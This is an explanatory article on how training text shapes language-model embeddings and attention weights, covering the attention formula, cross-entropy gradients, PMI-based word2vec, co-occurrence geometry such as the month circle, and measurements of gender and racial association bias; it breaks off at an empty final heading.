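# How training text shapes the weights and embeddings of large language models, and whether attention amplifies its biases

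## What a language model learns from and how attention works

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a very low one. A large language model does this with a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. Training then adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network gets better at predicting a huge body of text. In the process, the weights come to reflect patterns in that text, including skewed ones.

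That body of text is called the corpus. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), developers usually start with a crawl of the public web, add curated material such as Wikipedia and books, and filter the result. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even a corpus that large is not a representative sample of what people write. Authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it, and filtering shifts the mix again because classifiers meant to catch toxic text often flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English. Jurafsky and Martin note that C4, a filtered English web corpus of 156 billion tokens, seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news sites.

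The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the corpus. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and human preferences.

### One sentence through a small transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation. Before a transformer processes text, software cuts the text into tokens. In English most tokens are whole words, because English makes up so much of the training text. In German they tend to be smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin cite a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens.

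The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it, and adds information about the token's position. In the original transformer, each embedding had 512 numbers. A token's entry in the table is the same wherever the token appears, but its meaning can depend on the words around it. Attention brings in that context. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft, "it" means the chicken, but "it" would mean the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide".

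At every position the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query stands for the position as a gatherer of information, the key for the position as a possible source, and the value for what the source would pass on. To update the vector at "for", the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position so far: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With an invented query of (2, 0, 1, 0) for "for" and an invented key of (1, 3, 2, 0) for "thanks", the dot product is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4. The model divides this by the square root of the number of entries, here 2, and passes all the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. With made-up dot products for the other tokens:

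| Token | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| long | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| thanks | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.54 |
| for | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

The output is the weighted average of the values: 0.54 times the value of "thanks", plus 0.20 times the value of "for", and so on. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write

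$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. A language model also sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so that their weights come out as zero. Without this mask the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

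Two features of the formula matter for bias. The weights at each position sum to one, so when one token gains weight, others lose it. And the exponential turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. "Thanks" scores one point higher than "for" and gets 2.7 times its weight; it scores two points higher than "So" and gets 7.4 times its weight. The argument that attention exaggerates frequent tokens rests largely on this effect. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$ reduces it somewhat. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of queries and keys were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$. With their $d_k$ of 64, a typical score without the division would be around 8 in size, and a gap of 8 gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of another.

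Queries and keys affect the scores only in combination, so Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, merge the query and key matrices into one, $W_{qk}=W_qW_k^{\top}$. The unscaled score of positions $i$ and $j$ is then $x_i^{\top}W_{qk}\,x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at those positions. This query-key matrix holds what the model has learned about which tokens are relevant to which.

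Each layer has several parallel attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer. The model adds the heads' combined output to the vector already at each position, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Small models have 12 layers, the largest version of GPT-3 has 96, and some later models have more.

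After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "for" with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which uses a vocabulary of only four tokens, scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

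### What training pushes the predictions towards

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which at one position is

$$L=-\log p_w$$

with $p_w$ the probability that the model gave to $w$, the token that really came next. If the corpus continues with "all", the loss in the example is 0.82. Had it continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. Gradient descent computes how the average loss over many positions would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

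Where this leads is easiest to see from the scores. Write $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ before the softmax. Since $\log p_w = z_w-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, the loss is $-z_w+\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and its derivative with respect to any one score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=p_v-y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives this derivation in a few lines, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts the result in words: the probability the model assigned, minus what actually happened. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the push on each score is observed minus predicted.

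Single observations add up to frequencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains "The professor said that" 100 times, followed by "he" 70 times and "she" 30 times, and that an untrained model gives each word 0.5. Every "he" pushes the score of "he" up by 0.5 and every "she" pushes it down by 0.5. The net push over the 100 cases is 35 − 15 = 20, or 0.2 per case, which is the corpus frequency of 0.7 minus the predicted 0.5. In general, if token $v$ follows a context in a fraction $f_v$ of its $n$ occurrences, the total push is

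$$n\,(f_v-p_v)$$

and it vanishes only when the prediction equals the frequency. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) has the corresponding sum for a model's output layer. There the gradient for a token's output vector adds up predicted minus observed over every position in a batch, each term multiplied by the vector that the network computed at that position.

At the start of training, the model's predictions are close to uniform, so the first weight updates depend on how far the corpus departs from a uniform distribution. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) describes the weights in terms of corpus statistics, and one of its building blocks is a table of such departures. For each pair of tokens, the table gives how often the second directly follows the first, minus how often it would if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. The error signal also updates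 the attention weights. Saponati and colleagues prove that each training step changes the query-key matrix by a weighted sum of products of vectors, with one product for each pairing of a predicted token with a token in its context.

A model's predictions can match the frequencies in its training text exactly only if it can set its scores for each context independently. A transformer uses the same weights for every context, and most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so in practice it has to pool similar contexts. The amount of text in each group then affects what it learns. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated scoring of school science answers, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the gradient by group and found that each group is weighted by its share of the examples. High-scoring answers by English language learners made up less than 1 percent of their data, so a model could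 lower its average loss a good deal while fitting those answers badly.

### Skew, unfairness and the mixture of texts

"Bias" has two meanings here that are often confused. Statistical bias is a departure from some reference, as when the corpus has a larger share of American authors than the world does, or the model writes "he" more often than the corpus does. Moral bias is unfairness, treating some people worse than others without good reason. Jurafsky and Martin use the professor sentence to show how the first can lead to the second, since repeated exposure to such sentences might teach a model to associate professors only with male pronouns. But neither implies the other. A model that overuses the word "the" is statistically biased without being unfair to anyone. A model that exactly reproduces the statistics of a prejudiced corpus can still be unfair, even though it has added no statistical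 bias of its own.

Skew can also arise without involving groups of people, because a corpus contains unequal amounts of different kinds of text. These kinds differ in at least register, domain and framing. A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as news, instructions ("Chop the garlic finely") or forum talk ("tbh I just smash it with a pan"). A domain is a subject area or kind of source, such as law or medicine. Framing is the stance or angle from which a text presents its subject. Jurafsky and Martin cite Card and colleagues, who parsed speeches by US politicians to find where the speakers framed immigrants as contributors to society, with words like "hardworking" and "contribute", and where they spoke of excluding them, with verbs like "deport" and "reject". These properties vary separately. A medical journal and a patients' forum share a domain but differ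 in register, and two news reports on the same border policy can share a domain and register but frame the policy in opposite ways.

### Two measures of amplification

Bias amplification means that a skew in the model is larger than the same skew in its training data. One way to measure it is by subtraction. Wang and colleagues take the gap between two groups in the model's output and subtract the gap in the data:

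$$\text{amplification}=\Delta_{\text{model}}-\Delta_{\text{data}}$$

In an invented example, human raters give high scores to 40 percent of native speakers' answers and 25 percent of learners' answers, a gap of 15 points. The model gives high scores to 42 percent and 20 percent, a gap of 22 points, so amplification is 7 points. Zero would mean that the model preserves the gap, and a negative value would mean that it narrows or reverses the gap.

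Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, a theoretical study of transformers that recommend products or videos, use division instead. They define a token's exposure as the total attention weight on all its occurrences in a user's history, and compare the exposure of two tokens with their frequency:

$$\text{amplification ratio}=\frac{M_a/M_b}{f_a/f_b}$$

Here $M$ is exposure and $f$ is frequency, and Han and colleagues average the exposure ratio over the randomness of training. If token $a$ makes up 60 percent of the history and token $b$ 20 percent, the frequency ratio is 3. If they receive 72 and 12 percent of the attention, the exposure ratio is 6 and the amplification ratio is 2. An amplification ratio of 1 means that attention is proportional to frequency. The same calculation works for output probabilities, but the two amplification ratios should be kept separate, because a token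 can receive a lot of attention without becoming the next word.

Whether a model seems to increase or reduce a bias can depend on whether we compare groups by subtraction or division. Suppose a trait appears in 60 percent of corpus sentences about one group and 20 percent of those about another, and in 66 and 24 percent of the model's sentences about the same groups. The difference grows from 40 to 42 percentage points, which counts as amplification. But the ratio falls from 3 to 2.75, so the amplification ratio is 0.92, a slight reduction by this measure.

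Whether bias appears amplified also depends on whether one measures the model's probabilities or the text it generates. Suppose "he" follows "The professor said that" 70% of the time in the corpus, and the model gives it a probability of 0.7. The probabilities show no amplification. But if the software always picks the most probable token, "he" comes out every time, and the gap between "he" and "she" grows from 40 percentage points to 100 without any contribution from attention.

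Gradient training moves a model's predictions towards the frequencies in its corpus and stops when they match, so we should expect the model to copy the corpus's skew unless something else causes a different outcome. The question is whether trained models do copy this skew, enlarge it, or reduce it as they learn to use more of the context, and how much of the result is due to attention.

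## The view that embeddings mirror co-occurrence in the corpus

Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. The simplest account of how a corpus shapes a model builds on this, holding that the model's representation geometry (the distances, angles and shapes formed by its vectors) follows from co-occurrence, meaning how often each pair of words appears near each other in the training text. If so, a skewed association in the embeddings comes from a skewed association in the corpus and can be calculated from the co-occurrence counts, a calculation that works for one family of models.

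### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, a family of models that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, has no attention and only two small tables of vectors, one for words and one for their neighbours. The model learns to tell real pairs of nearby words in the corpus from fake pairs. For each real pair, the software makes $k$ fake ones by drawing neighbours at random. The model takes the dot product $z$ of each pair's two vectors and converts it into a probability that the pair is real, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

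Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what scores this training aims for. The rule of observed minus predicted gives the answer again. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a nearby pair drawn from the corpus consists of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall share of word $i$. Real pairs push the score up by a total proportional to $P_{ij}\,(1-\sigma(z_{ij}))$, and fake pairs push it down in proportion to $k\,P_iP_j\,\sigma(z_{ij})$. The two balance when

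$$z_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}-\log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if each were scattered at random. A pair that occurs together three times as often as chance has a PMI of 1.10, a pair at exactly the chance rate has a PMI of 0, and a pair at half that rate has a PMI of −0.69. The second term is the same constant for every pair. So word2vec approximates a huge table of PMI values by multiplying two much thinner tables of vectors. This is matrix factorisation, and it is implicit because the software never builds the huge table.

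PMI divides out how common each word is. "The" appears near "nurse" more often than "she" does, but it appears near everything, so its PMI with "nurse" is close to zero. These embeddings therefore reflect relative association, and being frequent does not by itself bring a word closer to others.

A vector of a few hundred numbers can't hold a row of many thousands, so something has to go. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what stays. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation that trains in much the same way, and solved it exactly. The resulting vectors factorise a normalised co-occurrence table:

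$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

The numerator is how often the pair occurs minus how often it would occur if the words were independent. The denominator is the average of those two frequencies, which puts common and rare pairs on one scale. For a pair that occurs three times as often as expected by chance, $M^{\star}$ is 1, close to the PMI of 1.10. The two measures differ mainly at the extremes, since two words that never co-occur have a PMI of minus infinity, while $M^{\star}$ always stays between −2 and 2.

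The vectors keep the table's strongest eigenmodes. Take four words, "ski", "December", "beach" and "August", and suppose that $M^{\star}$ is 1 for words of the same season (including a word with itself) and −1 for words of opposite seasons. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) then reproduces the whole table, since each entry is the product of two words' numbers. Multiplying the table by this pattern returns the same pattern, scaled up by 4. A pattern with that property is an eigenmode (or eigenvector), and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. A real table contains thousands of them, and an embedding with $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ largest:

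$$W_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

Here $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is word $i$'s value in eigenmode $\mu$, rescaled so that the pattern has length one, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. In the example, the rescaled pattern is (½, ½, −½, −½) and the square root of the eigenvalue, 4, is 2, so the winter words get an embedding of 1 and the summer words −1. Karkada and colleagues found that models learn such patterns one at a time during training, and that on Wikipedia each of the strongest patterns corresponds to a recognisable topic.

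### Why the months form a circle

Researchers had noticed that language models arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from co-occurrence counts. They assume that $M^{\star}$, which measures how often two months occur together relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, so it is the same for January and March as for June and August. Each row of the table of months is then the row above shifted by one month, and the eigenmodes of any such table are waves. The slowest pair, a cosine and a sine, completes one cycle a year. Plotting one against the other places each month 30 degrees on from the last, with January opposite July.

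The paper also predicts the size of each wave. Treat the year as a loop of length 2, so that a month takes up one sixth, and suppose the association between months decays exponentially over a distance $\sigma$. The embedding of month $i$, at position $x_i$, is then

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\,\big[a_1\cos(\pi x_i),\ a_1\sin(\pi x_i),\ a_2\cos(2\pi x_i),\ a_2\sin(2\pi x_i),\dots\big]$$

and for many evenly spaced words the amplitudes approach

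$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

Setting $\sigma=0.5$, a decay distance of three months chosen for illustration, gives $a_1=\sqrt{1/3.47}=0.54$. The next two amplitudes are 0.30 and 0.21. The exact formula for twelve words gives 0.55, 0.32 and 0.23. The once-a-year waves then account for about 56 percent of the variation among the months, which is why a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. The twice-a-year waves bend the circle, so in three dimensions the months lie on a saddle, like the rim of a Pringles crisp.

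Karkada and colleagues compared this with embeddings computed from 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, counting words as neighbours if they appeared within 16 words of each other. The month table did depend mostly on the interval, and the months formed the predicted circle once the researchers excluded "May", which is also a verb, when calculating the axes. They found the same circle inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, when they gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The theory correctly predicts the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their absolute scale, because real tables also have negative eigenvalues that the simple version leaves out.

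Years and US states also fit this view. The years from 1700 to 2020 lie along an open curve, with kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. The states spread out roughly as on a map. But the way text is split into tokens also affects the geometry. Gemma's strongest pattern for the states separates two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names. Gemma also splits years into digits and gives 1735 and 1835 similar vectors.

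### When the months never meet

Another experiment by Karkada and colleagues suggests that removing sentences in which certain words appear together may not remove the relationship between those words from the embeddings. In the Wikipedia table, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level, which made all the month-by-month entries zero. This simulates removing every sentence that mentions two months, although they edited only the table. They then computed embeddings for 25,000 words, with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them were close to the values in the unedited table.

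The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Hundreds of words vary with the season in this way, and the eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with their number. In the toy example, 1,000 words split between winter and summer would give an eigenvalue of 1,000. Erasing all the pairings among twelve of them changes the table by an amount of size 12, which rotates the main pattern by only about 1 percent. "December" keeps its place in the pattern because it still co-occurs with words like "ski".

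Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by shrinking the vocabulary. With the month pairings still erased, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough. Recovering the order also requires compression. An embedding with as many numbers as there are words can represent the empty block, whereas one with 1,000 numbers keeps the broad patterns and loses such exceptions.

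If a developer deleted every sentence containing both "nurse" and "she", "nurse" would still appear near "her", "mother" and "sister", which would still appear near "she". The month result suggests that much of the association would survive, although this extrapolates from the calendar to gender. Some evidence from actual deletion comes from a 2020 study by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, cited by Karkada and colleagues. It removed the sentences containing both words of pairs such as "king" and "queen" and found that the embeddings still captured the relation. An effective filter would have to account for the many words that carry gender indirectly, or change how the occupation appears across the corpus.

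Deletion should work better when nothing else in the corpus supports the association. A false rumour about one named person may appear in only a few sentences, with no words like "ski" and "beach" to restore the association.

The experiment also bears on bias amplification. The edited table contained no association between any two months, but the embeddings did. By the subtraction measure, the embeddings were therefore more skewed than the data, even though the method doesn't use attention. Compression pulls individual pairs towards the pattern their neighbours follow, so it can strengthen an association in some pairs and weaken it in others, even when it preserves the broad pattern.

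### Analogies and family trees

Word embeddings are famous for arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* by treating each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or not. Each attribute multiplies two words' chance of co-occurring by a factor that doesn't depend on their other attributes. Suppose the factor for gender is 1.2 when two words match and 0.8 when they differ, and the factor for royalty is 1.5 when they match and 0.5 when they differ. "King" and "queen" then co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance, and "king" and "man" 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times as often.

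PMI is a logarithm, so these products become sums, and each attribute contributes a separate term. Each attribute also gets a separate direction in the embeddings. The step from "man" to "king" changes only royalty, so adding it to "woman" leads to "queen".

On 19,544 standard analogies in 13 families, Korchinski and colleagues found that Wikipedia embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios did better than embeddings built from the ratios themselves, as their model predicts. Accuracy barely fell when they erased the direct co-occurrences of the paired words in each family. The explanation is the same as for the months. In their model, eight attributes give 256 possible words. The eigenvalue of an attribute grows in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance from erasing all pairs that differ in one attribute grows at most in proportion to the square root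 of that number, here 16. Not all real words fit this model, and they give "bank", which has several meanings, as an example.

In the case of social bias, gender can be an attribute like any other. An occupation's link to women is then its position along a direction that much of the vocabulary varies along. This again explains why editing a few word pairs has little effect.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied how embeddings come to reflect trees of categories, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They measured the distance between nouns in WordNet, a hand-made database of word relations, and found that $M^{\star}$ falls roughly exponentially as that distance grows. For words arranged in a regular tree, they prove that any steady decline with distance produces eigenmodes that run from coarse to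 fine. The largest has the same sign for every word, the next separates the two main branches, and later ones split those branches further.

Their fitted curve for living things is $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two words in the tree. For a tree of seven words ("organism" at the top, then "plant" and "animal", then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish"), it gives eigenvalues of about 3.5 for the shared pattern, 2.7 for plants against animals, and 1.8 each for flower against tree and bird against fish. A small embedding would therefore separate plants from animals before it separated birds from fish.

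Nava and Wyart found this ordering in word2vec embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which matched the predicted patterns much better than shuffled words did. Earlier researchers had explained tree-like geometry by its usefulness, since it would let a model change "bird" to "fish" without altering "animal". Nava and Wyart argue that the geometry may be useful but word counts are enough to produce it. Their evidence comes from unambiguous nouns that fit neatly into trees, a sample that favours their explanation.

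### Gender, occupation and race

Social associations can enter embeddings in the same way. Suppose "nurse" appears near "she" three times as often as expected by chance, and near "he" 0.6 times as often as expected. The PMI values are 1.10 and −0.51. Their difference, 1.61, is the natural logarithm of 5, because "nurse" is five times as common near "she" as near "he". Vectors that reproduce PMI must reproduce that difference. The same counts could arise because most nurses are women or because writers mention female nurses more often.

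Researchers measure such differences with the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, used a version that tests one word at a time. It compares a word $w$ with two sets of words, $A$ (such as "she", "woman" and "sister") and $B$ (such as "he", "man" and "brother"):

$$ES(w,A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\mathrm{sd}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

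The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect size is the difference in average cosine divided by the standard deviation over both sets. If "nurse" has an average cosine of 0.39 with the female words and 0.35 with the male ones, and the standard deviation is 0.05, the effect size is 0.8, which counts as large. A gap of 0.04 can produce a large effect size if the cosines within each set are close together, so the effect size reflects the consistency of an association more than the width of the gap.

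Caliskan and colleagues applied the original test to GloVe, another method based on co-occurrence counts, and found women's words closer to caregiving and men's words closer to careers. Chuthamsatid and colleagues ran their version on five newer embedding models, using up to 100,000 frequent words. Among the 100 most frequent words, 86 percent leaned male in the BGE model and 83 percent in Microsoft's. At 100,000 words, BGE's share fell to 54 percent and Microsoft's rose to 86 percent. In OpenAI's model, 62 percent of the top 100 words were closer to the female set. These shares include words that leaned only slightly.

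The racial comparison gave stronger results, with 81 to 95 percent of the 100,000 words closer to the White set than to the Black set in all five models. These results are hard to interpret because ChatGPT generated the word lists, and the White list includes "American", "British" and "French" while the Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Kenyan". Some of the lean may come from how much English text discusses the United States and Europe, which is also a skew in the corpus but a different one from racial prejudice.

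Chuthamsatid and colleagues did not examine the text behind the five models, so their results show that the associations exist but not where they came from. For word2vec, the link to word counts follows from the mathematics. For newer models it is a reasonable inference, but the reversed direction in OpenAI's model is a reason for caution, since either different text or different training could have caused the reversal.

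### Word frequency and the narrow cone

Although PMI divides out word frequency, trained transformers retain some traces of it. Their vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. This uneven spread across directions is called anisotropy.

One explanation follows from the observed-minus-predicted rule. A rare token almost never comes next, so nearly all its updates push its output vector away from the vectors that the network computes. Other rare tokens get nearly the same push, so their output vectors drift in the same direction. Many models use one table for both input embeddings and output vectors, so their input embeddings drift too.

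Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, used saved versions of several models from the later part of training to measure how far each token's embedding strayed from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the embeddings of frequent tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In two sizes of EuroBERT, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT differs because it learns to fill in masked words and because its developers balanced the languages in its training data.

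This shows that frequency affects how settled an embedding is, but not that frequency causes the cone. Other researchers attribute the cone to the attention mechanism itself, or to the way models encode syntax. Whatever its cause, the cone complicates the association tests, because part of a high cosine may come from it rather than from meaning. Nava and Wyart corrected for this before testing Gemma by subtracting the average vector and evening out the spread across directions. They reached similar conclusions without the correction.

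### Contexts that occur only once

One objection to this view is that word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, while a language model computes a new one in every sentence. For example, when Gemma 2 2B is given only the word "May", it places the word off the circle of months in every layer. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", its vector moves towards the circle over successive layers. Co-occurrence counts explain the circle, but not how the model uses the rest of the sentence to put "May" on it. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of that step.

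A partial answer is to count which words follow each context instead of which words appear near each other. Two contexts that are often followed by the same words should get similar vectors, just as two words with the same neighbours do. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops this idea and describes concepts as principal components, the main patterns of variation, in the statistics of the training data. But this approach requires contexts to share next words, and most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so each has a single next word and the table of counts is almost empty.

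*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested what happens when each example has only one correct answer. Existing theory, known as neural collapse, predicts that a model trained for long enough on such examples, with equally many per answer, will group them by answer and place the groups at equal distances from one another. Contexts about red circles would be no closer to contexts about red squares than to contexts about blue stars.

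The experiments used small transformers trained on artificial languages. The simplest language had 800 examples, each made of a unique number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct answer was one of eight labels, here "red circle", and the labels themselves had nothing in common. Early in training, contexts of the same colour or shape still grouped together. In some models the correlation with the ideal arrangement by meaning was close to 1. The correlation then declined, and by 10,000 passes through the data the larger models had moved towards equal distances. Two more complex languages, one with a simple word order and one with nested phrases, showed the same rise and fall.

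This rules out a strict version of the co-occurrence view, in which a model can group whole contexts only if they share a next word, but not a looser version that counts the words within each context. Although no context in the first language repeats, different contexts share words. For example, "dark red" appears in some examples labelled "red circle" and in others labelled "red square", so counts of how often each word appears with each label still carry information about colour. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a model without attention, which only adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to length one. They also proved that, under certain starting conditions, this model's first training step moves the contexts towards the arrangement by meaning.

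It is uncertain whether large language models ever reach the later stage. Training repeated the artificial languages thousands of times, while pretraining mostly uses fresh text. But pretraining also includes many short contexts, at the start of each passage, that recur with different next words. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether those few positions help establish the geometry or make little difference among the thousands that follow.

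## The view that early attention weights are built from corpus counts

Co-occurrence counts explain a good deal about how a model arranges its embeddings. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, by Im, Oh and colleagues, traces attention weights back to the corpus as well. It derives formulas for the weights of a simplified transformer during the first steps of training. In these formulas, every weight matrix, including attention's query-key matrix, is a product of a few tables of word counts.

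Their transformer has one attention head per layer, no feed-forward networks and no separate embeddings. Each token enters as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Every weight matrix therefore has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and each entry links two tokens. The value matrix determines what attention passes on from each token, and the output matrix turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

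### Three tables of counts

Three invented snippets are enough to show how the formulas work:

- nurse said she
- nurse thought she
- pilot said he

In each snippet, the model predicts the second word from the first and the third word from the first two, which makes six predictions in all.

The first table is the bigram mapping. For tokens $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|\mathcal V|}$$

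where $P(i)$ is the share of input positions that token $i$ occupies, $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes right after it, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first term is the pair's share of all predictions. "Nurse said" is one pair in six, so its value is 1/6, and the same goes for the other five pairs in the snippets. The second term is a centring term, the share the pair would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely to follow. If the snippets belong to a corpus with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, it is about 0.0001 for "nurse", small enough to ignore in the rest of the example.

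Unlike PMI, this table doesn't divide out word frequency. A pair that occurs twice as often has an entry roughly twice as large, even if chance alone would produce the extra occurrences.

The second table is the interchangeability mapping, which compares the words that come before two tokens:

$$\Sigma_{ij}=\sum_k \bar B_{ki}\,\bar B_{kj}$$

Two tokens get a high entry if the same words precede both, and also if both are common. "She" and "he" share one preceding word, "said", so their entry is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. "She" paired with itself gets 2/36, because "said" and "thought" both precede it. "He" paired with itself gets 1/36, so by this measure "he" is as close to "she" as to itself.

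Im and colleagues also computed the tables for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The words most interchangeable with "they" included "she", "he", "it" and the names Lily and Timmy. Those for "happy" included "excited" but also "sad", "scared" and "angry", because the mapping groups words by the slot they fill in a sentence, which opposites often share.

The third table is the context mapping, which looks further back:

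$$\bar\Phi_{ij}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac1k\sum_{m=1}^{k}P(\text{token }k{+}1\text{ is }i,\ \text{token }m\text{ is }j)-\mu_j$$

$T$ is the number of predictions per sequence, here 2, and $\mu_j$ is another centring term, which makes each column sum to zero. Each prediction of token $i$ contributes one unit, split equally among all earlier positions. "Nurse" is half the context of "she" in two snippets, so the entry for "she" and "nurse" is (½ + ½)/6 = 1/6. The entry for "he" and "pilot" is 1/12, and the entry for "he" and "nurse" is zero. In TinyStories, "fish" had high entries with "pond", "lake", "water" and "boat".

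The equal shares come from the untrained model. When all attention scores are zero, the softmax gives every earlier position the same weight, so the context mapping describes how the model combines earlier tokens before training changes the attention weights.

### Why the weights grow at different rates

If all the weights start at zero, the model initially gives every token the same probability. The first update, observed minus predicted, therefore adds up to the bigram mapping $\bar B$. After one step the output matrix is $\eta\bar B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. No other weights change, because the error signal reaches the value and query-key matrices only through matrices that are still zero.

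At the second step the output matrix is no longer zero, so some of the error signal reaches the value matrix. The signal carries one factor of $\eta$ from the output matrix, and the update multiplies it by another, so the value matrix becomes $\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$.

The query-key matrix has to wait for the third step, because its error signal passes through both of the others. By then the output matrix is about $2\eta\bar B$ and the value matrix contributes $\eta^2$, which makes $2\eta^3$. The step itself brings the fourth factor, so the query-key matrix becomes $2\eta^4\bar Q$, with $\bar Q$ a combination of the three tables. After $s$ steps the formulas are

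$$W_O\approx s\,\eta\,\bar B$$

$$V\approx\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$$

$$W_{qk}\approx\left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q$$

The binomial coefficients add up the contributions of successive steps. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.005, the multipliers after $s = 5$ steps are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrix and about 0.00000002 for the query-key matrix. As the number of steps grows, the multipliers approach $s\eta$, $(s\eta)^2/2$ and $(s\eta)^4/8$. Every layer has the same leading terms, so differences between layers develop only later.

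### What the snippets do to attention

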